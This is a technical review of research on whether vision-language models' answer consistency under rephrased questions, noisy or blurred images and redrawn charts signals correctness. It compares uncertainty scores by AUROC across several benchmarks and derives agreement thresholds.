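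Rosenfeld and colleagues take the remaining quarter as a sign of a direct relationship between the two kinds of stability, but that share may be an overestimate. Confidence still varies within each bin, which can keep the two entropies related, although the researchers report that the ratio changes little with the number of bins. Estimates of mutual information from limited data also tend to be too high, especially when the data are spread over many combinations of bins. Finally, token probability measures confidence imperfectly, so a better measure might account for more of the link between the entropies.

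### How many errors are stable?

Stable answers are more accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of all NaturalBench questions correctly. Its accuracy was 88% on questions where no image change altered its answer, and 91% on those where no change of any kind did. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore call stability a strong indicator of correctness.

The same figures can show how many errors the test would miss. Take 1,000 questions, of which the model gets 213 wrong. Under image changes, 710 answers are stable, and 12% of these, or about 85, are wrong. So 85 of the 213 errors, or 40%, are stable errors. In general,

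$$\text{share of errors that are stable} = \frac{\text{share of questions that are stable}\times(1-\text{accuracy if stable})}{1-\text{overall accuracy}}$$

The table applies this formula to each kind of change, and the last column applies the matching formula to correct answers.

| Changes applied | Questions with a stable answer | Accuracy if stable | Errors that are stable | Correct answers that are stable |
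|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 67% | 85% | 47% | 72% |
| Image changes | 71% | 88% | 40% | 79% |
| Translation | 61% | 87% | 37% | 67% |
| Rephrasing and image changes | 55% | 89% | 28% | 62% |
| All three | 43% | 91% | 18% | 50% |

The shares of stable errors are uncertain by about two percentage points because the published numbers are rounded. Another table in the source also implies that 64% of questions are stable under image changes, not 71%. If so, 36% of errors would persist under those changes.

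Almost half of the model's errors thus stay the same across ten rephrasings, and two in five stay the same across 27 changes to the image. A model may, for example, be relying on what such pictures usually show, so a small shift in the image would not change its answer. Applying every change cuts the share of stable errors to 18%, but also flags half of the correct answers as unstable.

The ratio between the last two columns determines how much a stable answer should raise one's trust. Stability under image changes is about twice as common among correct answers as among errors (79% against 40%), and stability under every change tested is 2.7 times as common. The 91% accuracy also depends heavily on the model being right on 79% of questions overall. If the same 2.7 ratio held on a benchmark where the model was right half the time, only 73% of fully stable answers would be correct.

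Stability under image changes, used as a yes-or-no score, has an AUROC of about 0.70 on these figures. Requiring stability under all three kinds of change lowers the AUROC to 0.66, because it excludes so many correct answers, even though the answers that remain are more accurate. A graded measure such as entropy could do somewhat better, since it also separates answers that changed once from those that changed ten times.

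When at least one image change altered the answer, the original answer was right 56% of the time. This is only slightly better than guessing, since most NaturalBench questions offer two options. A changed answer is therefore stronger evidence that the original answer is unreliable than an unchanged answer is that it is correct.

### Predicting one model's errors from another model's stability

Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the stability of some models' answers helps predict whether a different model will answer correctly. There would be no obvious reason for this if stability simply measured how sure a model is. The researchers recorded whether each question was stable for several small open models under the different types of change. They then trained a linear classifier on three quarters of the data to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer correctly, and tested it on the remaining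 quarter.

Gemini answered about 82% of NaturalBench questions correctly. A user who wanted 92% accuracy could accept about 36% of Gemini's answers using the classifier based on the small models' stability, or about 19% using Gemini's own confidence. The accepted answers would include 40% of all Gemini's correct answers with the classifier and 21% with Gemini's confidence. When the researchers lowered the confidence threshold enough to include 40% of the correct answers, accuracy among the selected answers was 87%.

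The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because it was trained on examples labelled by whether Gemini was right, and Gemini's confidence had no such training. Using the method requires a set of the large model's answers marked right or wrong, and the classifier might not work as well on a different kind of question.

Still, the result suggests that stability partly reflects how difficult a question is for vision-language models in general. Stability is only modestly correlated between models, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.35 among the five open models and the highest between the two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Combining several models probably helps because each model's stability is a different, imperfect measure of the same difficulty.

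Newer models also seem to share difficulties. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models at 522 visual tasks. For the median task that at least five models failed, 80% of the failures had the same cause, such as missing a decisive visual cue. Because models share these causes, one model's instability can help predict another's errors. But the models can also make the same mistake, so answers that are stable across a group of models may still all be wrong.

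### Comparing whole models

The comparisons so far have been between answers from one model. *MM-R3* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more consistent models are also more accurate, using nine models and three tasks. The models answered three rephrasings of a question, described a place shown in four visual styles, and named an object hidden behind a mask that varied in shape, colour or number of lines. Two replies counted as consistent if their similarity in meaning scored above 0.7.

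The mismatch between accuracy and consistency was clearest for the hidden objects. BLIP-2 named the right object 28% of the time and was 82% consistent, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 55% of the time and was 45% consistent. Choosing the more consistent model would therefore have meant choosing the one that was about half as accurate. Chou and colleagues point out that a model can be "trivially consistent" by answering every input with the same phrase.

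They conclude that accuracy and consistency diverge, but their figures support the weaker claim that more accurate models tended to be more consistent, with some large exceptions. Ranking the nine models by accuracy and again by consistency gives rank correlations of 0.78 for rephrasing, 0.75 for restyled images and 0.52 for hidden objects. Nine models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

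Chou and colleagues also calculated consistency for wrong answers alone. For GPT-4o on restyled images, it was 78%, against 80% for all answers. This comparison is weak because only 16% of GPT-4o's answers were correct, so wrong answers make up most of the overall figure too. Rephrasing allows a better comparison because GPT-4o was right 47% of the time. Its consistency there was 47% among wrong answers and 61% overall, so its correct answers must have been considerably more consistent than its errors. Within a single model, these results fit the link that Rosenfeld and colleagues found, even though consistency is an unreliable way to choose between models.

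Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, compared 22 models on seven datasets and kept accuracy, certainty and consistency apart. Their altered images include blurred, brightened and rotated versions. They combine accuracy and certainty in a reliability score. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of possible answers and $\mathcal{C}$ the subset that the model's probabilities mark as plausible, then in its basic form

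$$\text{certainty} = 1-\frac{|\mathcal{C}|-1}{|\mathcal{P}|-1} \qquad\qquad \text{reliability} = (2\cdot\text{accuracy}-1)\cdot\text{certainty}$$

A model with an accuracy of 0.3 and a certainty of 0.8 scores −0.32, while a model with the same accuracy and a certainty of 0.1 scores −0.04. The score thus penalises a confidently wrong model more than an unsure one, which consistency alone cannot do. The InternVL2 family ranked as the most reliable, and models from the same family tended to be sensitive to the same changes.

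The certainty in this score depends partly on whether the model's answers are correct, although it is meant to be separate from correctness. Schmalfuss and colleagues choose the plausible answers by conformal prediction, a method that makes the set large enough to contain the correct answer about 90% of the time. If a model often gives high probability to wrong answers, the set has to include less probable options, and certainty falls. A confidently wrong model can therefore look less certain in this score than its probabilities suggest.

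### Consistent success in the strongest current models

The models in these experiments are now old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on simple images. The best recent evidence on the strongest current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), in which Google researchers gave 18 models 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), the tasks form 136 families of four related prompts, and 316 of the prompts include an image.

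The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every attempt. This stricter measure requires 16 correct answers per family, from four attempts at each of the four prompts, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both measures, answering 97.8% of prompts correctly on one try and passing 92.4% of families.

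Some drop is inevitable when a pass requires 16 correct answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, with a 2.2% chance on each attempt, it would pass only 70% of families. It passes 92.4%, so its failures cluster in a small number of families, much as the changed answers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B cluster in a minority of images. All five leading models also solved every family at least once, so part of the shortfall comes from failing to repeat a success.

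Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and extra reasoning before answering helped much less with images than with text. The error rates on this test probably overstate how often the models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers built it from prompts on which at least one of five earlier models had made a mistake.

The 86% measures reliability, meaning repeated success, and does not test whether consistency works as a confidence score. The variants in a family can change the objects or layout as well as the wording, so the correct answer may differ between variants, and an unchanged answer could be a mistake. Like Shah and colleagues' consensus score, the measure counts only correct answers, so it treats a stable error the same as a wrong answer that varies.

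Models still often fail repeatedly on harder visual tests. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models attempted 2,876 items three times each, and all eight failed 461 of the items (16%) in every run. The count does not distinguish models that gave the same wrong answer three times from models whose wrong answers varied, so it does not show how many of these failures were stable errors.

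## Should one perturb the words, the image or both?

Rosenfeld and colleagues found that confidence correlated more strongly with stability under image changes (0.76) than with stability under rephrasing (0.28), which is a reason to prefer image changes. But combining the two may help catch errors, since fewer of the model's errors stayed the same under both kinds of change (28%) than under either alone.

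### Blurring and rephrasing together

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, perturb the image and the question at the same time. Their method works as follows:

1. The vision-language model answers the original question with almost no randomness. The score will judge this answer.
2. The researchers blur the image five times, each time slightly more.
3. A small language model rephrases the question five times, with more randomness each time, so that later versions tend to differ more from the original.
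4. The vision-language model answers five pairs, from the mildest blur with the mildest rephrasing to the strongest with the strongest.
5. The score is the semantic entropy of the five answers. If it exceeds 1, the method flags the original answer as probably wrong.

They compare blurring to taking off a pair of glasses. A short-sighted person who still sees the same object without them is probably sure of what it is.

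Because the threshold is fixed at 1, the method never flags an answer when the model's five responses fall into only two groups. Their entropy is then at most 0.67 nats, or 0.97 bits. On a yes-or-no question, the method can't flag anything unless the model replies with something other than yes or no.

Zhang and colleagues tested each part of the method with LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet, a benchmark of 218 varied free-text questions. Resampling alone correctly classified 72.5% of the answers as right or wrong. Rephrasing the question raised this to 74.3%, blurring the image to 77.1%, and doing both to 82.1%. These are gains of 4, 10 and 21 questions over resampling, so doing both gained more than the sum of the separate gains.

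That result depends heavily on the settings. With weaker or stronger blur, accuracy fell to about 76%. With a larger language model writing the rephrasings, it fell to 73.4%, below the figure for blurring alone, and with the smallest one it fell to 50.9%. Zhang and colleagues compared all these settings on the same 218 questions, and their chosen ones did best each time, so part of the gain may come from fitting the method to the test. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can also rise even when the score ranks answers no better. Perturbation makes answers more varied, which pushes more of them over the threshold, and if a model is usually wrong, flagging more answers raises accuracy. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

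### Does rewording drown out the image?

Huy and colleagues object that the combined score may mostly measure sensitivity to wording. They first compared how far paraphrasing and image noise move the input. For each question, they made eight paraphrases and eight noisy copies of the image, then used a separate model to turn every pair of image and question into a vector. On A-OKVQA, whose questions call for common sense and general knowledge, the mean cosine distance from the original was 0.056 for paraphrases and 0.012 for noisy images. Paraphrases moved the input four to five times as far as image noise did on all four datasets they tried.

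This comparison holds for one strength of noise, and stronger noise would move the input further. That isn't necessarily a fault, because in Yang and colleagues' formula a disturbance that affects all questions equally doesn't change the ranking of the answers. It matters more which kind of change decides the answer.

To find out, Huy and colleagues combined every paraphrase with every noisy image. With $L$ paraphrases and $M$ images, this gives a grid of $L \times M$ replies, which they grouped by meaning. Let $n_c(l)$ be the number of replies in group $c$ that came from paraphrase $l$, and $n_c(m)$ the number that came from image $m$. Text purity is the average share of a group that comes from its most common paraphrase, and image purity is the same for images. With larger groups weighted more heavily, the two measures simplify to

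$$P_T = \frac{1}{LM}\sum_c \max_l n_c(l) \qquad\qquad P_I = \frac{1}{LM}\sum_c \max_m n_c(m)$$

Suppose there are eight paraphrases and eight noisy images, giving 64 replies. Six paraphrases always produce "pouch" and the other two always produce "bag", whatever the noise. A single paraphrase supplies at most eight replies to each group, so text purity is (8 + 8)/64 = 25%. Each image supplies six replies to the "pouch" group and two to the "bag" group, so image purity is (6 + 2)/64 = 12.5%, the lowest possible value.

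| Model on VILP | Text purity | Image purity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 54.3% | 38.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 54.1% | 43.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | 47.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemma3 | 37.4% | 34.6% |

Text purity is higher than image purity for all four models, but the comparison is fair only if the grid has as many paraphrases as images. If every reply is the same, text purity is $1/L$ and image purity is $1/M$. Five paraphrases and ten images would then give 20% and 10%, although neither kind of change had any effect. Huy and colleagues do not report $L$ or $M$. They used eight of each when they measured distances, and if they did the same here, unequal counts do not explain the gap.

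Even then, wording can't explain all the variation. If wording alone decided the answers, image purity would be 12.5% on an eight-by-eight grid, but the measured values are about three times that. Either noise changed some answers or the replies varied by chance, which can also raise image purity because a group with a single reply counts as 100% pure on both measures. For Gemma3, the two measures differ by less than three percentage points. The grid therefore supports the claim that paraphrases affect answers more than mild noise does, but the size of the difference varies greatly between models.

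### Scoring answers from noisy images

Huy and colleagues' own method, Visual Semantic Entropy, leaves the question unchanged:

1. The model answers the original query without random decoding.
2. The researchers make ten copies of the image and add random noise of one fixed, small strength to each (a standard deviation of 20).
3. The model answers the question once for each copy, this time with random decoding.
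4. A language model measures how much the ten answers differ in meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups the similar ones.
5. In each group, the answer closest to all the others becomes the group's representative.
6. The score is the average distance between the representatives of two answers drawn at random.

If group $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of the answers and has representative $p_k$, the score is

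$$u = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\, w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'})$$

where $d$ is the distance in meaning. A high score suggests that the original answer is wrong.

Unlike entropy, this score depends on how different the answers are. In an invented example, six of ten answers are "pouch", two are "bag" and two are "pocket", with distances of 0.3 between pouch and bag, 0.4 between pouch and pocket and 0.6 between bag and pocket. The score is 0.22. If six answers are "pouch" and four are "dog", at a distance of 0.9, the score rises to 0.43. Entropy falls from 0.95 to 0.67 nats, because it depends only on how many answers are in each group.

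Zhang and colleagues increase the blur step by step. Huy and colleagues keep the noise at one strength, and argue that a heavily altered image is in effect a different input, so one can infer little about the original from a changed answer. Their method still mixes two sources of variation, since random decoding can change an answer even when the noise has no effect.

### What noise can recover that resampling misses

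Resampling draws every answer from the same set of probabilities, so a confident model rarely varies its answer. Adding noise changes the input, so the probabilities can differ between noisy copies, and some copies of the bag image may favour "bag" over "pouch".

To test this explanation, Huy and colleagues measured how definite a model's reading of an image was, separately from its answer. A vision-language model represents an image as a series of visual tokens. The researchers passed the final internal state of each visual token through the layer that normally produces word probabilities, computed the entropy of the resulting distribution and averaged it over the image. A low average means that the distributions tend to be concentrated on a few words.

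They applied the measure to images on which Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly. The images came from the misleading part of VILP, a dataset in which the wording of a question suggests an answer that the picture contradicts. Resampling produced varied answers for the 20% of images with the least definite readings, but little variation for the 20% with the most definite readings, even though those answers were also wrong. Adding noise to the images in the second group increased the variation.

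The increase in entropy was small. It averaged 0.16 nats for Qwen2.5-VL on VILP, or roughly one changed answer for every two questions, since changing one of ten identical answers raises entropy from 0 to 0.33 nats. For Gemma3, and for both models on a second dataset, the average increase was below 0.1. All the answers in this experiment were wrong, so it can't show whether noise raises entropy just as much for correct answers. If it does, adding noise would not improve the ranking.

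### Which method ranks answers best?

Huy and colleagues compared AUROC for several methods on A-OKVQA:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemma3 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.635 | 0.654 | 0.580 | 0.700 | 0.630 |
| Average token probability | 0.612 | 0.508 | 0.634 | 0.556 | 0.593 |
| Resampling (semantic entropy) | 0.702 | 0.732 | 0.622 | 0.746 | 0.775 |
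| New questions (Khan and Fu) | 0.731 | 0.712 | 0.602 | 0.720 | 0.734 |
| Blur and rephrasing (VL-Uncertainty) | 0.756 | 0.715 | 0.616 | 0.706 | 0.781 |
| Image noise (Visual Semantic Entropy) | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.724 | 0.798 | 0.792 |

Image noise does best with every model. Combining blur with rephrasing clearly beats resampling only with Qwen2.5-VL, and does worse than resampling with three of the five models. On MM-Vet, the benchmark Zhang and colleagues used in their own tests, the combined method also scored lower than resampling, with 0.659 against 0.716 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.693 against 0.722 for Gemma3. These are different models from LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the results make it doubtful that the original gain carries over.

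The methods in the table differ in how they score the answers as well as in what they perturb. Huy and colleagues also tested the effect of noise separately. Adding noise to the images while keeping ordinary semantic entropy raised AUROC from 0.702 to 0.761 for Qwen2.5-VL, and by 0.04 for both Gemma3 and Qwen3-VL. Replacing entropy with their distance-based score added only another 0.003 to 0.022, so most of the improvement comes from the noise.

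They also report that noise raises the AUROC of a rival score, based on the distances between all pairs of answers, by up to 0.095. That figure is probably a mistake, because the starting values used here for Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3, 0.700 and 0.651, are listed in the main A-OKVQA results for Gemma3 and LLaVA-NeXT. With the starting values from the main results, noise raises the rival score's AUROC by 0.046 for Gemma3 and lowers it by 0.024 for Qwen2.5-VL.

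The advantage over resampling also depends on the questions. On OK-VQA, image noise improved on resampling by only about 0.01 for three of the four models. If a model reads the picture correctly but lacks the outside knowledge that these questions require, adding noise reveals little.

Two other datasets use images that contradict expectations. VILP has 300 easy images and 600 misleading ones. *VLMs Are Biased* has 458 examples that can lead a model to answer from memorised associations.

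| Method | VILP, Qwen2.5-VL | VILP, Gemma3 | VLMs Are Biased, Qwen2.5-VL | VLMs Are Biased, Gemma3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.521 | 0.503 | 0.722 | 0.600 |
| Average token entropy | 0.507 | 0.528 | 0.537 | 0.694 |
| Resampling | 0.535 | 0.660 | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| New questions | 0.515 | 0.540 | 0.697 | 0.737 |
| Image noise | 0.650 | 0.665 | 0.826 | 0.776 |

On VILP with Qwen2.5-VL, image noise reaches only 0.650, and every other method is close to chance. With Gemma3, image noise beats resampling by 0.005, which is too small a difference to matter on 900 questions. Results on *VLMs Are Biased* are much better, so contradicting expectations doesn't by itself prevent these scores from detecting errors.

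### When altering the image doesn't help

In *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering*, Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from image changes alone. They put more than 12,000 open-ended questions about chest X-rays to CheXagent, a medical model. Semantic entropy from plain resampling had an AUROC of 0.865. When they slightly cropped, rotated, shifted or brightened the image before each sample, the AUROC was 0.863, and with stronger changes it was 0.857.

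They argue that mild changes to a medical image may not affect a model that answers mostly from expectation, while stronger changes can destroy the detail the diagnosis depends on. They therefore compare the model's answers with those it gives for a deliberately distorted image, and give more weight to answers that lose probability under the distortion. This raised AUROC to 0.874, or to 0.878 when combined with the mild changes.

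These results may differ from those of Huy and colleagues partly because the images were changed in different ways. Huy and colleagues tested four kinds of change on A-OKVQA. With Gemma3, small rotations and shifts gave an AUROC of 0.742, no better than the 0.745 for unaltered images, while colour changes gave 0.754, noise 0.778 and blur 0.782. Liao and colleagues used geometric and colour changes, the two less effective kinds. With Qwen2.5-VL, however, all four kinds helped.

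The two groups also use noise for opposite purposes. Liao and colleagues use it to distort an X-ray, combining noise that has a standard deviation of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 with a second type of noise. Huy and colleagues add noise of about 0.08 on the same scale, but they treat it as a small change that preserves the content. Both choices can be reasonable, because an X-ray finding may be a faint difference in grey that noise hides, while a bag remains recognisable. The same strength of noise therefore can't be assumed harmless for every image.

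It isn't clear that image noise measures doubt about the relevant part of the picture. Huy and colleagues located the objects named in each question and its answer, then added noise only inside or only outside those regions. AUROC was 0.791 with noise inside them, 0.752 with noise outside and 0.783 with noise across the whole image. They conclude that the relevant regions drive the score. But the same method without noise scores 0.711 with Qwen2.5-VL, so noise outside the relevant regions still provides more than half of the gain. The score probably also reflects a general instability in how the model handles the question.

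### Do scores respond to the part that is degraded?

If perturbing the image measures only uncertainty about the image, the score should rise when the picture is poor and stay the same when only the question is unclear. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have come closest so far to testing this, in *VLM-UQBench*. They selected 572 questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs and sorted them into four sets: clean items, poor images, invalid or subjective questions, and questions that the image doesn't settle. AUROC here measures how well a score separates each difficult set from the clean one, not how well it detects wrong answers.

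VL-Uncertainty, which blurs the image and rephrases the question, did worse than resampling in 14 of 15 comparisons under the same settings, mostly by a few hundredths of AUROC. The comparisons covered five models and three kinds of difficulty. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and poor images, for example, AUROC was 0.51 for VL-Uncertainty and 0.59 for resampling. The combined perturbation may do worse because it also varies the answers to clean items, which narrows the gap between clean and difficult items.

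These results only partly support the objection that combined perturbation mostly measures wording. With four of the five models, VL-Uncertainty detected faulty questions better than faulty images. But plain resampling had the same bias to about the same degree, so perturbing the question doesn't seem to be the cause. Wang and colleagues did not test Visual Semantic Entropy, so it is unclear whether image noise alone would respond mainly to poor images.

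They also degraded clean items on purpose and checked how often three resampling scores rose. Sampling ten new answers can raise a score by chance, so they counted only rises beyond that level:

| What they degraded | Settings in which scores rose beyond chance |
|---|---|
| Image (such as blur, noise or darkening) | 117 of 168 (70%) |
| Question (such as typos or missing words) | 61 of 120 (51%) |
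| Match between question and image | 16 of 40 (40%) |

With a stricter estimate of chance, the numbers fall to 95, 51 and 7, in the same order. The scores therefore rise when either part is damaged, more often when it is the image. But a user can't tell from a rise which part is at fault, and so can't tell whether to retake the photograph or reword the question.

Mild edits had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues re-compressed images, trimmed their edges, slightly changed their brightness, and altered the punctuation of questions and paraphrased them. Scores rose about as often as expected by chance. The exception was Gemma 4 12B, whose scores rose for 56% of items after edits to the question but only 50%, the chance level, after edits to the image. This fits the finding that wording affects a model more than small image changes.

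Wang and colleagues added noise to images from CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. The noise had a standard deviation of 50, two and a half times the strength that Huy and colleagues use, and it turned correct answers into wrong ones on 34% of counting questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At this strength, a changed answer may mean only that the model can no longer make out the objects.

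The rise in a score also predicted these new errors only weakly. Across all the degradations and scores tested, it ranked answers that had become wrong above those that had stayed correct with a median AUROC of 0.60. The score on the degraded input alone, without comparison to the original, reached 0.69.

Answer length, a simpler cue, can account for some of the apparent success. With Gemma 4 12B, the number of words in the answer separated poor images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The model declined to answer for 71% of the poor images and 3% of the clean ones, and refusals differ in length from ordinary answers. A refusal is already a sign of doubt, so a more complicated score is useful only if it adds information that refusals don't provide.

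### Audio and video

Few studies of other media separate the effect of the words from that of the recording. *Surprisingly Fragile* (Stewart, Horawalavithana and colleagues, 2025) reworded questions about images, videos and speech for two older models. On images, rewording cut one model's score for word overlap with the correct answer from 0.69 to 0.35. On video and speech, both models scored below 0.05 even on the original questions, so we can learn little from those results about the effect of wording. The study measured only the quality of the answers, not the models' confidence.

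*Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends VL-Uncertainty to video, audio and 3D scans. It changes the volume or pitch of recordings, drops frames from videos and rephrases the question. The method had a higher AUROC than resampling on all three audio datasets. The largest gain was on Clotho, a collection of sound clips, where AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.78. On two of the three video datasets, AUROC stayed close to chance, at 0.55 and 0.52. Because the method changes the recording and the question together, the audio gains could come from either change or both.

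*FESTA* (Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy, 2025) also combines rewordings with altered recordings, using 300 questions about the order, duration and number of sounds. It reports a 30% relative improvement in AUROC for audio models. But its score also draws on changes that should alter the correct answer, so the improvement can't be attributed to consistency alone.

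## How much agreement makes an answer probably correct?

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 88% of the NaturalBench questions where no image change altered its answer, but a user can't infer from that figure how much agreement to require elsewhere. Photographs also make this hard to measure, because altering one may change the correct answer. Khanbayov and Kurban avoid this problem with their redrawn charts.

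### Charts that keep their answer

The chart set *RENDEQ* has 1,050 items with eight drawings each. One item is a bar chart with the question "Which category has the highest value?" The values are 93.8 for South, 92.8 for Site D, 82.5 for Q4, 8.2 for Site C and 5.3 for Q3, so the answer is South. The drawings differ only in style, including the plotting library (the software that draws the chart).

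If $D$ is the data, $q$ the question and $\theta_i$ the style of drawing $i$, then one program produces the image and another computes the correct answer:

$$x_i = R(D;\theta_i) \qquad\qquad a^* = a^*(D,q)$$

The second formula does not include style, so changing the style cannot change the answer. This argument does not apply to a photograph, because nobody has the data that generated the scene.

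The proof shows that the correct answer is the same for every drawing, but some drawings may be harder to read than others. South leads Site D by about 1%, and that gap is probably easier to see in a large drawing with gridlines than in a small one without them. Still, if a model answers "South" for one drawing and "Site D" for another, at least one reply must be wrong.

The items cover seven types of chart, and the questions ask for a value, a comparison, a highest or lowest point, the direction of a trend or some arithmetic. About 30% have numerical answers. For these, agreement is the share of replies within 5% of the median reply.

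### What agreement estimates

Suppose the style of each drawing is chosen at random and independently. A model then gives each possible answer $a$ with some probability $P(a)$. As the number of drawings $K$ grows, the share of replies that give each answer approaches that answer's probability. Agreement is the largest of these shares, so

$$\text{agreement} \;\longrightarrow\; \pi = \max_a P(a)$$

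Agreement estimates how likely the model is to give its most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. According to *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025), with enough independent votes, the most popular option is almost certain to be right if the right option is the most probable one, and almost certain to be wrong if another option is more probable. Sampling more answers from a model therefore makes the vote settle on whatever the model tends to answer.

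Numerical answers behave the same way. The median reply approaches the median of the model's readings, and its random scatter shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. If the model usually reads a chart 10% too high, the median stays about 10% too high however many drawings the model sees.

The value of $\pi$ also depends on which styles the researcher uses. For example, a model might answer "South" whenever the Matplotlib library drew the chart and "Site D" whenever Plotly did. Its $\pi$ would be 0.5 if each library drew half of the charts, but 0.9 if one drew 90% of them. High agreement therefore means little unless the reader knows what varied between the drawings.

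### Why a few replies overstate agreement

On average, agreement overstates $\pi$, the probability of the model's most probable answer. Researchers don't know in advance which answer that is, so they use the one that came up most often, and it may owe part of its lead to chance. In any set of replies, the largest share is at least as big as the share of the most probable answer, which averages $\pi$, so agreement must average $\pi$ or more. With a single reply, agreement is always 1. The overstatement shrinks as replies accumulate, but it never quite disappears unless the model always gives the same answer.

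Suppose a model has four possible answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Two replies match with probability 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.34. Agreement is 1 if they match and 0.5 if they don't, so it averages 0.34 × 1 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.67, although $\pi$ is 0.5. With eight replies, the average falls to 0.54.

Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias, but it estimates a different quantity, the probability that two replies match (0.34 in this example). On the real charts, it averaged 0.09 to 0.11 lower than agreement. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that the bias would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is weak evidence of bias because pairwise agreement can never exceed agreement for the same set of replies.

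### A threshold based on how wrong answers spread

High agreement can guarantee a correct answer only if no single wrong answer could have attracted so many replies. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct answer and $\beta$ the probability of the most common wrong one. The wrong answers together have probability $1-p$. Suppose that none of them holds more than $1/L$ of this amount:

$$\beta \le \frac{1-p}{L}$$

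If the model's most common answer is wrong, then $\pi = \beta$, and therefore

$$\pi \le \frac{1-p}{L} \le \frac{1}{L}$$

So if $\pi$ is above $1/L$, the most common answer must be correct. The table applies this to a question where the model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and wrong answers with a total probability of 0.6.

| Wrong answers | L | Threshold 1/L | π | Most common answer |
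|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Wrong |
| Two at 0.3 each | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Right, but below the threshold |
| Three at 0.2 each | 3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | Right and above the threshold |

The model is equally likely to be right in all three cases. If the probability of a wrong answer all falls on one answer, agreement approaches 0.6 and the vote is wrong. If it is split equally over three wrong answers, agreement approaches only 0.4, but the vote is right. The rule identifies only some of the correct answers, so an answer below the threshold can still be correct, as in the two-way split.

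A yes-or-no question has a single wrong answer, so $L$ is 1 and no amount of agreement can guarantee correctness. With $m$ possible answers, $L$ is at most $m-1$, and only when the wrong answers are equally common. Real errors are less evenly spread. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated that when GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong, evenly spread errors would produce only 34% to 55% of the agreement in its replies.

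The guarantee also applies to $\pi$, not to the agreement observed in a handful of replies. In the three-way split, the most common of eight replies is wrong about 42% of the time, with ties broken at random. Even when five or more of the eight match, their shared answer is wrong about 15% of the time. Sampling more replies reduces this risk in the three-way split, but in the first case, where one wrong answer has probability 0.6, it makes the most common reply more likely to be wrong.

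### How concentrated the errors were

Calculating $L$ requires the correct answer, so a user can't do it for a new question. Khanbayov and Kurban propose measuring $L$ on charts with known answers and applying the resulting threshold elsewhere. They estimated $L$ for every item that had a non-numerical answer and where a model's most common reply was wrong. The median was 1.33 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 1.50 for InternVL2-8B. These values are in the paper's appendix, but its limitations section still lists $L$ as unmeasured, probably because that text is left over from an earlier draft.

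An $L$ of 1.33 means the most common wrong answer made up three quarters of the wrong replies. The medians correspond to agreement thresholds of 0.75 for the Qwen models and 0.67 for InternVL2-8B.

A threshold set from the median $L$ can't guarantee that any particular answer is correct, because about half of the wrongly answered items have an $L$ at or below the median and need a threshold at least as high as the one the median gives. For 27% to 31% of them, $L$ was exactly 1, meaning that all the wrong replies were the same. A guarantee for every item would have to use the lowest $L$, which is 1, and so couldn't certify any answer as correct.

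Eight replies also give only a rough estimate of $L$. Chance inflates the share of the leading wrong answer, just as it inflates agreement, so the true values of $L$ are probably somewhat higher. A low $L$ can also occur without high agreement. If five replies are "Site D" and three are "South", $L$ is 1 but agreement is only 0.625.

### Accuracy at each level of agreement

Accuracy at each level of agreement is more useful. In these figures, an item counts as correct if the model answered correctly on more than half of the item's drawings. The number of items is in brackets.

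| Drawings that agree | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 91% (430) | 86% (381) | 92% (284) |
| 7 of 8 | 81% (211) | 80% (175) | 86% (188) |
| 6 of 8 | 58% (116) | 55% (134) | 68% (135) |
| 5 of 8 | 47% (108) | 38% (152) | 44% (152) |
| 4 of 8 | 1% (87) | 1% (107) | 2% (114) |

The collapse in accuracy at four of eight comes almost entirely from the marking rule. When only half of the replies agree, the model has given its most common answer for no more than half of the drawings, even if that answer is correct. Above that level, accuracy rises steeply with agreement, and an answer given for six drawings is much less trustworthy than one given for all eight.

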